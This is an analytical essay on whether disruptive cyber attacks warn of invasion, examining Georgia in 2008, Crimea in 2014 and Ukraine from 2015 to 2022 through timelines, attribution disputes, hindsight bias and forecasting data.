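Hidden access may be a better sign of war than disruption, because an attacker needs that access in place to carry out sabotage on the first day. Before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft detected Russian attempts to gain access that could be used to gather intelligence on Ukraine's military and foreign partnerships, and later to destroy critical infrastructure. Kerttunen also found that Russian intelligence operations intensified before the offensive.

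Like other espionage, such intrusions are routine, so they are weak evidence of a coming war. *Cyber Effects in Warfare* gives the example of Buckshot Yankee, a 2008 case in which Russian spies penetrated classified US military networks. No war between the two countries followed. A sudden change in the spies' targets may reveal more than their presence. An intruder who moves from ministries' email to air defences or railway timetables is collecting information an invading army would need.

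Defenders also have to notice the intrusion and understand its purpose. According to Maschmeyer, all the power companies hit in Ukraine's 2015 blackout had discovered the break-in months earlier, but none reported it or acted on it.

### One set of intrusions, three readings

The Lonergans faced this problem in January 2022, when they analysed the Ukraine crisis for Good Authority. They found three ways to interpret a reported rise in Russian intrusions into Ukrainian government agencies and the energy sector in December 2021.

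Russia might have been preparing for war. It had used cyber attacks around its earlier military operations, and might have been trying to spread distrust of the Ukrainian government or get ready to disrupt military communications. Alternatively, Vladimir Putin might have been looking for a way to avoid war. He had taken a hard public line, and a cyber campaign could convince the hawks around him that he was acting, without violence that might provoke the West. The timing might also have been a coincidence, since Russia routinely probes its rivals' networks, though the Lonergans thought this unlikely.

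These readings called for opposite policies. If Russia was preparing to invade, then under deterrence theory the United States and its allies should make stronger threats, and concessions might persuade Putin that they lacked resolve. If he was looking for a way out of the crisis, or if the hacking had nothing to do with it, threats could make it harder for him to back down and make war more likely. The Lonergans advised against drawing conclusions from the hacking alone and recommended direct talks about it, including over the hotline set up for nuclear emergencies.

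Putin's decision to invade shows that he did not settle for hacking as an alternative to war, but the December intrusions may still have been routine spying, which would also have continued until the troops moved. The Lonergans' caution was reasonable given their evidence, but a government also had to consider the troop movements, which were a much clearer sign of war.

### Objections to the idea that hacking calms crises

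Fischerkeller (2021), in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, warned policymakers against relying on cyber attacks as a way out of a crisis. No two nuclear-armed powers of similar strength had used such attacks in a crisis, so policymakers had no direct experience to learn from. The effects are also hard to predict. Malware can spread beyond its target, a network may serve both soldiers and civilians, and damage to a small power grid can cascade into a larger one. During a crisis, the victim is more likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack.

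Fischerkeller also rejects the idea that attacks with reversible effects are safer. He relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's theory of bargaining, in which a state gains the advantage by leaving its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. A state that announces it can undo its attack leaves itself a way to back down, and the opponent may take this as a lack of will and push harder.

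Fischerkeller's criticism of Jensen and Valeriano's evidence is especially damaging to their case. Some of that evidence came from a dataset of cyber disputes between rivals, but he found that none of those disputes included an event that scholars would class as an international crisis. More came from simulations in which participants first chose whether to de-escalate, then picked from options the researchers had already labelled de-escalatory. The simulations could show which tools people prefer for calming a crisis, but not whether the other side would calm down. In US Naval War College games, by contrast, players generally considered cyber attacks highly escalatory.

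Healey and Jervis accept that hacking can relieve pressure in quiet times, when neither side wants a war, but they think it can add to the pressure in an acute crisis. Healey explains that a government may dismiss a disruptive attack in peacetime as part of the usual spying, then respond aggressively to a smaller one in a crisis because it looks like the prelude to a surprise attack. War on the Rocks' *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence* rates the risk of escalation from cyber operations themselves as fairly low, but warns that ambiguous cyber signals in a nuclear crisis could do more harm than good.

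If these critics are right, a cyber incident can raise the chance of war by provoking the victim, even when the attacker was trying to avoid war. Such an incident would not be a sign that the attacker plans to invade.

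## Georgia in 2008 and Crimea in 2014

In July 2008, junk traffic knocked the website of Georgia's president offline for about a day. Twenty days later Georgia was at war, first with the breakaway region of South Ossetia and within hours with Russia. Some later writers call the July attack a rehearsal, which would make it a nearly textbook warning indicator. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 may also have had a warning sign, a cable that a German officer says his team noticed weeks in advance. Whether either counts as a warning depends on the order of events and on what people thought before they knew the outcome.

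### Georgia from April to August 2008

South Ossetia and Abkhazia broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s, and Russian peacekeepers had been in both regions ever since. IIFFMCG's *Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia* (2009), the report of a European Union inquiry led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, describes in detail how that arrangement collapsed. Most of the dates below come from it. The hour of the first concerted attack on 8 August comes from Shadowserver, a volunteer group that tracks malicious traffic. All times are local.

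| Date | On the ground | On the networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | The Russian air force shoots down a Georgian drone over Abkhazia | |
| 3–4 July | A bomb kills a South Ossetian militia leader, and mortar fire hits the regional capital, Tskhinvali | |
| 8 July | Four Russian military aircraft enter Georgian airspace | |
| 15 July – 2 August | About 8,000 Russian troops exercise near the border. In mid-July, a US-led exercise brings about 2,000 troops to a base outside Tbilisi | 18–20 July: a denial-of-service attack blocks the president's website |
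| 1–4 August | The two sides exchange the heaviest fire since 2004, and South Ossetia starts evacuating civilians to Russia | |
| 7 August | Georgian artillery opens fire on South Ossetia at 23:50 | Disputed reports of attacks on the president's site and of hijacked Georgian traffic |
| 8 August | Russian aircraft strike Georgia in the morning. Russian troops enter South Ossetia, at 14:30 by Russia's account | About 18:00: the first concerted attack on government and media sites |
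| 9 August | Air strikes near Abkhazia open a second front | Hackers deface the Foreign Ministry's site and attack news portals |
| 10–11 August | Georgian troops leave South Ossetia, and Russian troops follow them into the rest of Georgia | Attacks continue |
| 12 August | Ceasefire | The president's site, by now on an American server, is still under attack |

The July attack came from a botnet, a network of infected computers that one operator controls remotely. On 20 July, Nazario (2008) sent the technical details to other network security specialists in *political ddos?*. The operator had used the infected machines to flood the site with requests, some of which contained the words "win+love+in+Rusia". According to Nazario's log, the flood began late in the evening of 18 July, Tbilisi time, and stopped the next morning. Shadowserver saw interruptions until 20 July. Other websites on the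 same server also went down, including that of the state welfare and employment agency.

Nobody established who operated the botnet. Shadowserver had no solid proof that the people behind the controlling server were Russian, as Wilson reported in *President of Georgia's Site Under Attack* (2008). It did note that Russian operators often used that type of botnet software, and that the registration details, though apparently bogus, pointed to Russia. The server was in the United States. Replying to Nazario in *political ddos?*, Thomas (2008) said that its internet address had already served another botnet in March and malware in June, which looks more like ordinary criminal equipment than a military asset. Waterman (2008), in *Russia behind Georgia cyberwar?*, cited an analyst who said Russian network specialists thought Ukraine had staged the attack to discredit Russia.

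The August attacks were much bigger. *Georgia DDoS Attacks* (Nazario, 2008) recorded one that peaked at 814 megabits per second, enough to bring down almost any common website at the time. The attacks lasted two and a quarter hours on average and six hours at the longest. Most Georgian government and media sites went down or were defaced at some point in the first days. The National Bank suspended electronic services from 8 to 19 August, according to *Understanding Cyberwarfare* (Modern War Institute, 2018). The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti also lost its site for more than ten hours, in an attack blamed on Georgian hackers.

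Sources disagree about how much the attacks mattered to the war. Deibert, Rohozinski and Crete-Nishihata argue in *Cyclones in cyberspace* (2012) that cyberspace played a "significant, if not decisive, role" (quoted in iRevolutions' *Cyclones in Cyberspace?*). Nazario told Dark Reading (*Scrutiny of botnet activity indicates Russia's attacks on Georgia weren't state-sponsored*, 2008) that Georgia needed almost none of the sites for daily operations. Both can be right, because the government lost much of its ability to give its own account of events while its army could still use its radios. But the attacks hit public websites rather than military communications, so they were weaker evidence of a coming invasion.

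### Who ran the August attacks

After a year of study, the US Cyber Consequences Unit, an independent research institute, concluded that the attackers were civilians, with little or no direct government involvement, but that someone had told the organisers what the Russian military intended. Its main evidence was that the attackers registered domain names and put up new websites so fast that "all of the steps had to have been prepared earlier" (quoted in Redmond Channel Partner, 2009). The signal to start must also have gone out before the public knew about the fighting. ITPro's *Russian cyber criminals supported Georgia attacks* reports the unit's findings that botnets linked to organised crime carried out the first wave and that some of the other attackers were recruited from social networks.

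Outsiders can't check much of this, because the institute published a summary and gave the full report only to US officials and selected security professionals. The speed of the attacks is also weaker evidence of a tip-off than it seems. Georgians and South Ossetians had been shelling each other for a week by 7 August, so a hacker who followed the news had good reason to prepare without one.

A second argument was that Russian forces had left Georgia's media and communications facilities standing, presumably because hackers were already targeting them. Route Fifty's *When bits and bytes replace bullets and bombs* (2009) called this one of the most interesting details of the campaign. But IIFFMCG lists communication facilities among the targets of Russian air strikes.

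Nazario and a colleague at the security company Arbor Networks thought the attackers were probably outside either government, partly because some of the same botnets had hit both Georgian and Russian sites. They didn't know whether the motive was nationalism, anger or money. Their view agrees with the institute's that the attackers were civilians, but leaves open whether anyone in the military had briefed them. Russia denied involvement. Eka Tkeshelashvili, Georgia's foreign minister during the war, conceded that her evidence would not be enough for a criminal court (reprinted in Small Wars Journal, 2023).

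Nobody had shown that a state was behind the hackers, and whether the law of armed conflict applied depended partly on that. In November 2008, Eneken Tikk and colleagues at NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn published *Cyber Attacks Against Georgia: Legal Lessons Identified*, which discusses whether that law could apply, according to O'Reilly's *The Legal Status of Cyber Warfare*. The lack of proof is a bigger problem for forecasters, because an attack by angry volunteers reveals nothing about a government's plans.

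### How the war began

The EU mission found that large-scale fighting began when Georgia, whose websites had gone down in July, shelled Tskhinvali on the night of 7 August on the orders of its president, Mikheil Saakashvili. That sequence doesn't fit a pattern in which one state hacks another and then invades it.

Georgia said it was countering a Russian invasion. The mission could not substantiate a large Russian incursion before 8 August or verify that Russia was about to launch a major attack, but it had no access to intelligence reports or satellite images. It did find signs that some Russian forces other than peacekeepers were already in South Ossetia, and that volunteers or mercenaries had arrived from Russia. It also found that much of Russia's response went far beyond defending its peacekeepers and broke international law. These findings do not make Georgia solely responsible for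 the war. But the July hackers could have known that war was coming only if they foresaw the order Saakashvili gave 20 days later or knew of a Russian plan to provoke that order.

The July cyberattack may still have been a sign of a contingency plan rather than of a decision to fight. Russia had signalled that it would intervene if Georgia attacked South Ossetia. IIFFMCG reports that most analysts thought the Russian operation was well planned, and that some units stayed near the border when the July exercise ended. Abkhaz forces started deploying for their own attack on 6 August. People preparing for a war that Georgia might start could also have prepared hacking to accompany it.

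Only the attacks reported on 7 August could have given warning in the last hours before the fighting. CircleID's *Did Russian Cyber Attacks Precede Military Action?* relayed a blog's claim that the president's site had been under attack since that day, and the EU mission listed a takeover of several Georgian servers by outsiders on the same day. The mission based that list mainly on a news story about Georgia's accusations against Russia. The first concerted attack reported by Shadowserver came about 18 hours after the Georgian guns opened fire, and after Russian aircraft had begun bombing. Even if the reports of attacks on 7 August are right, the lead time was less than a day, and troops were already moving on the roads to South Ossetia.

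### Was the July attack a rehearsal?

In September 2008, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, wrote that the July attack "appeared to be a dress rehearsal" for August. The Atlantic Council's *Russian Cyber Strategy and the War Against Georgia* also treats the July attack as a sign of foresight, and says hackers had target lists ready on the first day of the war.

Some evidence supports this. The attackers used the same basic technique in July and August and hit the president's site both times. Shadowserver had seen the July control server come online only weeks before, and the server had attacked nobody else, so its operator seems to have set it up for this attack. The Cyber Consequences Unit found further signs of preparation. Weitz (2009), summarising its study, mentions that the artwork used to deface one Georgian website dated from March 2006.

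The 2006 artwork, however, is better explained by a long-standing grudge than by a plan for August 2008. The attackers also used different tools each time. The July operator used a MachBot botnet, while the August attackers used several botnets, including one called Black Energy that Arbor singled out as important. The organisers would have learned little about attacking dozens of websites from flooding one for about a day. Nazario wrote in August that such attacks often happen in the region when tensions flare, so the July attack may have reflected only bad relations that were already obvious.

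The closest precedents for the July 2008 cyberattack on Georgia gave no reason for alarm either, since neither had led to war. In 2007, hackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic after the government decided to move a Soviet war memorial. Only weeks before the Georgian attack, hackers defaced about 300 Lithuanian websites after Lithuania banned Soviet symbols.

Nobody seems to have treated the attack as a warning at the time. On or shortly before 25 July, two weeks before the war, an official at US-CERT, the American government's cyber emergency team, told Waterman, "We don't think it is part of anything larger," though the team had passed the details to intelligence analysts at the Department of Homeland Security. *Denial of Service Attack Against Georgia* (Liston, 2008) advised network administrators to check their logs for infected machines. Saakashvili's office denied that anything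 had happened. Its spokesman told Kiguradze that the site "didn't stop even for a minute" (*Saakashvili administration denies crippling hacker attack on president's website*).

Nazario came closest to treating the attack as a warning of war. He linked it to the quarrel between Moscow and Tbilisi over the breakaway regions and Georgia's hopes of joining NATO, but he was explaining why the attack happened and did not predict a war from it.

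The US-CERT official was wrong about what followed but may have been right about the attack. If a nationalist with a rented botnet carried out the July attack, it was not part of anything larger, and the war came for other reasons. The attack counts as a correct warning if war must follow within 30 days, but if the limit is two weeks, the attack is a false alarm and the war is a miss.

Other indicators were stronger and came earlier, so an analyst who had followed them could have learned very little from one blocked website. By the time the website failed, Russian aircraft had openly crossed the border, Georgia had asked for an extraordinary session of the UN Security Council, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had held a special meeting on the crisis. The EU mission judged that in early July the conflict already seemed about to break out.

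### Crimea before and after the seizure

On 27 February 2014, armed men without insignia took over Crimea's parliament, days after Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, had fled Kyiv. Vladimir Putin later acknowledged that they were Russian soldiers. Apart from the rise in malware traffic that FireEye reported, which disrupted nothing, the main network incidents happened during or after the seizure of Crimea.

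Most of the disruption was physical. On 28 February, armed men were patrolling the airport at Simferopol, the regional capital. Later that day, unidentified people sabotaged the equipment of Ukrtelecom, Ukraine's largest telecommunications company, according to Nextgov's *Attackers seize Crimea telecom nodes and destroy cables* (2014). According to an account in the archive of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, this happened in the evening, and armed men took control of several transmission centres and cut off part of the peninsula's telephone, internet and mobile service. The Ukrainian human rights group KHPG recorded that men in unmarked uniforms also seized state broadcasters that day.

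The damage was smaller than the first headlines suggested. Ukrtelecom said it had lost the connections between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine, but people in Crimea told the Kyiv Post that service returned after a few hours (*Ukrtelekom says Internet, phone connections interrupted between Crimea and rest of Ukraine*). Renesys, which monitors internet traffic, could not at first confirm any outage (Domaining Africa, *Ukraine is in turmoil but it's still online, here's why*).

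Deccan Herald's *Ukraine says communications hit* reported that the Ukrainian government's main website was offline for about 72 hours after Russian forces took control of Crimea. On 4 March the head of Ukraine's security service, Valentyn Nalyvaichenko, said that equipment illegally installed in Crimea was disrupting the mobile phones of members of parliament. Pro-Russian hackers defaced Ukrainian news sites around the same time, according to Silicon UK.

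All of this supports the view that disruption complements force, but the disruption gave no warning. Soldiers who hold a telephone exchange don't need to hack it, and they can cut a cable without months of preparation or any risk of losing surprise. Such an operation may therefore begin without an earlier cyber incident, even when the attacker badly wants to control communications.

### The cable across the Kerch Strait

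Volker Kozok, a lieutenant colonel and cybersecurity expert in the German armed forces, told Esri (2019), a maker of mapping software, that there was a sign beforehand. In January 2014, he said, he and his colleagues saw Russia laying what looked like an undersea cable across the Kerch Strait, which separates Russia from Crimea. The 46-kilometre cable ended on the peninsula. When they placed it on a map of the world's internet cables, they inferred that Russia meant to control Crimea's online communications.

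If the date is right, this was a good indicator, with a lead time of four to eight weeks. Crimea's internet connections ran through mainland Ukraine, so an occupier would need such a cable. But it belongs with the supply depots and transport in Grabo's indicator lists and is nothing like a disruptive cyber incident.

Reports from 2014 give a different date. The Moscow Times' *Rostelecom Close to Completing Underwater Cable to Crimea* (2014), published on 14 April, reports that state-controlled Rostelecom started construction in late March, after the annexation. It describes a 40-kilometre line to the strait and a 6-kilometre underwater section, which add up to Kozok's 46. Interfax (2015) also gives the length as 46 kilometres and reports that Rostelecom finished the line in April 2014. Madory (2014), who worked for Renesys, wrote that Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev ordered the cable after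 the annexation in March. The work took little more than a month, according to Internet Monitor's *The Russification of Crimea's Internet Begins With The Kerch Strait Cable*.

Kozok seems to be describing the same cable, so either his date is two months early or he saw preparatory work that the press missed. A military analyst might notice survey ships that no journalist was looking for, so the second is possible. But his account appeared five years later, on the site of a company whose product it praises, and he does not describe warning anyone in January 2014. Without a document from that month, the cable is better evidence of how Russia consolidated its hold on Crimea than of how anyone could have foreseen the seizure.

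### Hindsight in case histories

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe that it was easier to foresee than it was. It can distort a case history even when everyone involved is honest. Kozok, for example, may remember a March cable as a January one because the story makes more sense in that order.

Hindsight also affects which incidents people remember as warning signs. People regard the attack on Saakashvili's website as a rehearsal because a war followed. If the talks that diplomats tried to arrange on 7 August had succeeded, people would now remember the attack as one more protest by hackers, like the defacement of Lithuanian websites. A historian who starts from wars and looks backwards will nearly always find an incident of some kind, but will rarely come across incidents that no war followed.

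de Waal (2015), in *The Still-Topical Tagliavini Report*, complained that many people were rewriting the history of the Georgian war in the light of the Ukraine crisis. After Crimea, people could more easily picture the 2008 war as a planned Russian invasion that began with hacking, and forget that Georgia had shelled Tskhinvali.

The best protection against hindsight is to rely on what people wrote before they knew the outcome. In emails and news reports from July 2008, specialists described the incident in Georgia as a political attack and expected nothing more. For the cable in Crimea, the records from 2014 contradict what people later remembered.

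The lead times below run to the first shelling on 7 August 2008 and to the seizure of Crimea's parliament on 27 February 2014.

| Incident | Date | Lead time | Attribution at the time | Other indicators then visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the Georgian president's website | 18–20 July 2008 | 20 days | Unknown operator, with technical links to Russia | Border clashes, Russian overflights, military exercises |
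| Reported attacks on Georgian servers | 7 August 2008 | Less than a day, if the reports are right | Unclear | Evacuation of civilians, artillery fire, Georgian troop movements |
| Attacks on Georgian government and media sites | From 8 August 2008 | None; about 18 hours late | Georgia blamed Russia, which denied it; Arbor saw no evidence of state sponsorship | War already under way |
| Sabotage of telecommunications in Crimea | 28 February 2014 | None; one day late | Unidentified armed men, whom Ukraine took for Russians | Parliament seized, armed men at the airport |
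| Interference with Ukrainian politicians' phones | Reported 4 March 2014 | None; several days late | Ukraine traced it to equipment in Crimea | Occupation already under way |
| Kerch Strait cable (not a disruptive incident) | January 2014 according to Kozok; late March according to press reports | Four to eight weeks, or none | Rostelecom, openly, by April | In January, protests in Kyiv; in March, the annexation itself |

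## Ukraine from the 2015 power cut to the 2022 invasion

In the cases of Georgia and Crimea, analysts start from a war and look for earlier incidents. After 2014, Russian hackers attacked Ukraine repeatedly for more than six years, so here analysts can instead start from each disruptive incident and check whether an invasion followed. Some fighting followed every incident, because Russia already held Crimea and was fighting alongside separatists in the Donbas, Ukraine's eastern region. Analysts therefore have to check for a new or sharply widened invasion.

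### Seven attacks and one invasion

Ukraine suffered about 288,000 cyber attacks in the first ten months of 2021, according to official figures cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Is Ukraine ready for cyberwar with Russia?* That is nearly 950 a day, so the test needs a strict definition of an incident. The table includes only major disruptive attacks that governments or security companies attributed to Russia.

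| Attack | Date | Effect | New invasion within 30 days? | Within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First power cut | 23 December 2015 | About 230,000 customers lost power for several hours | No | No |
| Second power cut | 17 December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power briefly | No | No |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | A wiper disguised as ransomware hit banks, newspapers and large companies | No | No |
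| Defacements and WhisperGate wiper | 13–14 January 2022 | About 70 government websites defaced, dozens of computers hit by the wiper | No | Yes, after 41 days |
| Denial-of-service attacks | 15–16 February 2022 | Banks and the Defence Ministry's website disrupted | Yes, after 9 days | Yes |
| HermeticWiper | 23 February 2022 | Data destroyed on hundreds of computers | Yes, after about 12 hours | Yes |
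| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | Tens of thousands of satellite modems disabled | Yes, after an hour at most | Yes |

RANE's *In Ukraine, a Massive Hack Fuels Fears of Russian Cyberattacks* (2022) attributes the first power cut and NotPetya to the Sandworm group. The second power cut came closest to being followed by a military escalation. Six weeks later, heavy fighting broke out around the Donbas town of Avdiivka, but the front line hardly moved and Russia did not widen its invasion.

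If an attack counts as a correct warning only when an invasion follows within 30 days, four of the seven attacks were false alarms, including the January 2022 attacks that people now remember as the warning. With a 90-day limit, three were false alarms. Both counts overstate the indicator's accuracy, because the last four attacks were part of the same crisis and preceded the same invasion. If each crisis counts once, there were three false alarms and one correct alarm under either limit.

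The same record gives a rough likelihood ratio. These years contain about 25 periods of 90 days. Major attacks occurred in the one period that ended in the invasion and in three of the other 24, or about 13%. Dividing 100% by 13% gives a ratio of 8, but the 100% is based on a single war and deserves little trust. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, changes the two figures to 67% and 15% and the ratio to about 4. If the chance of war between two rivals in the next 90 days is 1%, a ratio of 4 raises the estimate to about 4%. A forecaster who made that adjustment after NotPetya would still have considered war unlikely, and no invasion followed within 90 days.

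### The build-up of spring 2021

Troop movements also caused a false alarm in March and April 2021, when Russia massed forces near Ukraine. In late April, Russia announced that the forces would return to their bases, and no invasion followed.

Many of the troops seem to have stayed or come back. In *How likely is large-scale war in Ukraine?*, Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, Frolova and Pavliuchyk estimated that about 127,000 Russian servicemen were along the border, in the occupied Donbas and in Crimea on 23 January 2022. They wrote that the number "has not increased since April" and was too small for a full-scale offensive. Much as Grabo recommended, they worked from a list of things an invading army would need. They looked for several hundred thousand troops, strategic reserves, a tested wartime command system and enough mobile hospitals, and found none of these. They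 correctly concluded that Russia could not attack on a large scale for at least two or three weeks, but wrongly thought it unlikely to do so in 2022. Russia invaded with fewer than 200,000 troops. A force similar in size to January's had gathered the previous spring without invading, which made the real preparations look less alarming.

Microsoft's *An overview of Russia's cyberattack activity in Ukraine* (2022) dates Russian pre-positioning to March 2021, when groups that had attacked Ukraine only occasionally became more active against it and its allies. By the middle of the year, one group had broken into a company that built management systems for Ukraine's Defence Ministry. Ukraine accounted for 19% of the warnings about state-backed hackers that Microsoft sent to customers worldwide in the year to June 2021, second only to the United States. But few people could have known about this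 activity at the time, and Microsoft published its account two months after the invasion. Microsoft also acknowledges that it is hard to say when long-running espionage became preparation for war.

None of the major disruptive attacks happened during the build-up of spring 2021, which is the best evidence in favour of the indicator. A forecaster who waited for both a build-up and a disruptive attack would have stayed calm in April 2021 and become worried in January 2022. But this comparison rests on one build-up that led to war, with an attack, and one that didn't, without an attack. From these two cases, Laplace's rule estimates the probability of an attack at 67% in a build-up that leads to war and 33% in one that doesn't. Once troops had massed, the history of Russia and Ukraine therefore supported a likelihood ratio of no more than 2.

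### January and February 2022, day by day

Public warnings of an invasion came two months before the first cyberattack of 2022. On 15 November 2021, NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, spoke of a "significant, large Russian military build-up". Five days later, according to Recorded Future (2022), Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said that Russia was preparing to attack by the end of January or the beginning of February. The invasion came about three weeks later than he predicted. In December, American intelligence reported that Russia had plans to invade with 175,000 troops. The United States estimated that 70,000 Russian troops were then at the border, while Ukraine estimated more than 90,000, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021).

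The table follows the next six weeks, in Kyiv time.

| Date | Cyber attacks and attribution | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | WhisperGate appears on Ukrainian computers | Talks between Russia and the West fail, with about 100,000 Russian troops near Ukraine |
| 14 January | Hackers deface government websites | US officials say Russia has sent saboteurs to stage a pretext for war |
| 15–16 January | Microsoft reveals the wiper but can't name the attackers. Ukraine blames Russia, though one official suspects a Belarusian group | |
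| By 21 January | | Russian troops arrive in Belarus, north of Kyiv |
| 11 February | | The United States makes its warnings more urgent |
| 15–16 February | Denial-of-service attacks hit banks and the Defence Ministry | Russia says it is withdrawing some troops |
| 18 February | The United States and Britain blame Russian military intelligence, the GRU | The United States puts Russian forces at 169,000–190,000 |
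| 21 February | Ukraine's computer emergency team warns of more attacks | Vladimir Putin recognises two separatist republics in the Donbas and orders troops in |
| 23 February | More denial-of-service attacks. HermeticWiper appears just before 17:00 | |
| 24 February | The Viasat attack begins at about 05:02 | The invasion begins at about 05:00 |

The January defacements were part of a wider effort to frighten people. On 13 January alone, according to CEPA, police in Kharkiv received 234 bomb alerts, all of them hoaxes. The website attacks also quickly became mixed up with other news. Republic World's *Russia could invade Ukraine within a month* reported both the hack and an American intelligence warning of invasion. Anyone who became more worried that weekend would have had trouble telling which of the two had caused it.

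Ukraine's digital ministry said on 16 January that the evidence pointed to Russia. But DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) noted that Serhiy Demedyuk, deputy secretary of the country's security council, told Reuters the attackers could be UNC1151, a group connected to Belarusian intelligence. On 15 January Microsoft could not link the wiper to any group it knew, and it still could not in a later update in late February, after the war had begun (Microsoft, 2022). It did not list the attackers as suspected members of the GRU until April.

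The United States took three days to attribute the mid-February attacks to Russia, compared with more than seven months to formally blame it for NotPetya. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022), Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, called the speed "very unusual" and said the government had hurried because Russia counts on slow attribution to keep acting unpunished. As evidence, she said that computers the GRU was known to use had sent large volumes of traffic to Ukrainian addresses.

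A reporter then asked Neuberger whether the attacks were a signal that Russia was going to invade. She had already described them as consistent with groundwork for more disruptive attacks that might accompany an invasion. She did not say yes, but answered that more attacks would probably follow if Russia decided to invade. The US government had identified the culprit in three days, but it could not, or would not, infer from the attacks whether Russia intended to invade.

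Ukrainian officials called the denial-of-service attacks the worst in the country's history, but Roland Dobbins of the network security company Netscout thought them unremarkable by world standards, according to FOX6's *Russia behind cyberattacks on Ukraine's defense ministry, major banks, White House says*. The attackers also sent text messages telling bank customers that cash machines were out of service. PrivatBank, the country's largest commercial bank, was working again within hours, according to *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion*.

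HermeticWiper was more serious. ESET's *HermeticWiper* (2022) reported that the wiper had reached hundreds of computers, and that in at least one case the attackers had already been inside the victim's network. The file's timestamp gave a compilation date of 28 December 2021, eight weeks before the invasion. That date would have been a valuable clue in December, but defenders could read the timestamp only after the attackers had used the wiper.

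Within two days of the attacks of 23 February, Ukraine's cyber security agency had blamed them on the Russian secret service, Savage and Torruella (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes. But on 1 March ESET still couldn't say which group had released the wiper, according to Tech Newsday's *New wiper malware used against Ukraine could be used against other targets* (2022).

The Viasat attack gave less warning of the invasion than the hour in CASSIS's account. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) puts the first malicious traffic at 05:02 in Kyiv, within minutes of Putin's televised announcement of the invasion. The attackers had got in through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that controlled customers' modems, and sent commands that overwrote the modems' memory. The largest drop in connections began at about 06:15, when Russian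 missiles were already landing. Press reports collected in Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* show that American officials told reporters in late March that Russian military hackers were responsible. The formal accusation came in May.

The attacks that came early enough to act on looked the most like ordinary harassment. Those in January 2022 came 41 days before the invasion, which left Ukraine time to call up reserves and move aircraft, but they amounted to some defaced websites and a wiper on a few dozen machines. Ukraine had far better evidence only on the evening before the invasion, about 12 hours ahead.

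### What the public forecasts imply

Forecasts published at the time show how much this news changed people's minds. Metaculus is a website where volunteers estimate the probability of future events and are scored on accuracy. In December 2021 it opened a question on whether Russia would invade new Ukrainian territory before 2023, which 1,157 people eventually answered. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the community's forecast on five dates.

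The combined likelihood ratio of everything forecasters learned during an interval is the odds at its end divided by the odds at its start. Between the first two dates, the odds rose from 35:65 to 52:48, which gives a ratio of about 2.0.

| Interval | Forecast | Combined likelihood ratio | Major new cyber attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December – 18 January | 35% to 52% | 2.0 | Defacements and WhisperGate |
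| 18 January – 12 February | 52% to 65% | 1.7 | None |
| 12–19 February | 65% to 75% | 1.6 | Denial-of-service attacks |
| 19–22 February | 75% to 89% | 2.7 | None |

The ratio of 2 in the first row does not isolate the effect of the January attacks, even though the 2021 and 2022 build-ups suggest the same ratio. In the same interval, the talks with Russia failed, Russia kept moving troops, and American officials accused it of planning a staged provocation. Likelihood ratios multiply, so if these three pieces of news and the cyber attacks were equally strong evidence, each had a ratio of about 1.2. The attacks alone would then have raised the forecast from 35% to 39%, though their actual effect may have been larger, or zero. Even daily forecasts could not separate the causes well, because the talks collapsed the day before the defacements and American officials made their accusation on the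 day of the defacements.

In the last interval before the invasion week, from 12 to 19 February, the effect of the attacks on the banks again can't be separated from that of other news. Forecasters also learned of the new American troop estimate, shelling in the Donbas and a Kremlin threat of "military-technical" measures. Russia's claim to be withdrawing troops may have lowered the forecast. If it did, the rest of the news raised the forecast by more than the ratio of 1.6 suggests, and the attacks may have had a larger effect too.

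The forecast odds rose by a factor of 3.2 across the two intervals with a major attack, which lasted 44 days in total, and by a factor of 4.6 across the two without one, which lasted 28 days in total. Some forecasters update late, so part of the effect of the January attacks may have shown up in the second interval. But late updating can hardly explain the rise in the last interval, when the forecast jumped from 75% to 89% in three days. The obvious cause was Putin's order to send troops into the separatist republics.

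The Metaculus community did not forecast the invasion especially well. Its average score on *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021) was −6.1, where answering 50% every day would score zero. The long stretch of forecasts below 50% in December and early January lowered the score more than the high forecasts in February raised it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd of 174 also finished at 89%, on a stricter question that required at least 50,000 Russian troops.

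### What moved the forecasters

Several forecasters explained their reasoning, and cyber attacks hardly feature in it. In *Mantic Monday*, Alexander surveyed the main forecasting sites in mid-February and found most of their estimates between 48% and 60%. He noticed a large jump on Friday, 11 February, when the US government made its warnings more urgent but before the denial-of-service attacks. Alexander had ignored the American warnings because he couldn't see the evidence behind them, and he concluded that better-informed people had not ignored them.

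Clay Graubard, one of the most accurate forecasters, ran a forecasting website and gave his estimates of the chance of invasion in 80,000 Hours' *Clay Graubard, Robert de Neufville forecasting Ukraine* (2022). Around 1 January, before any of the 2022 cyberattacks, his estimate was 62%. In January, the month of the first attacks, it rose early on, then fell as the United States and Russia held serious talks and France and Germany tried to revive the peace process for the Donbas. When those efforts failed, he raised it to 88% at the start of February. It was above 90% by 12 February, three days before the attacks on the banks, and at least 99% by 20 or 21 February, before the wipers.

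Robert de Neufville, who had earned the title "superforecaster" in tournaments, thought in January that an invasion made no sense for Russia and so probably wouldn't happen. He later called this mirror imaging, the mistake of assuming that an adversary sees things as the analyst does. He changed his mind in February, partly because Russia was moving blood supplies and changing its rules on conscripts. He said these steps could still be a bluff, but it would have to be "a really good bluff". He also began to take Putin's statements about Ukraine more seriously.

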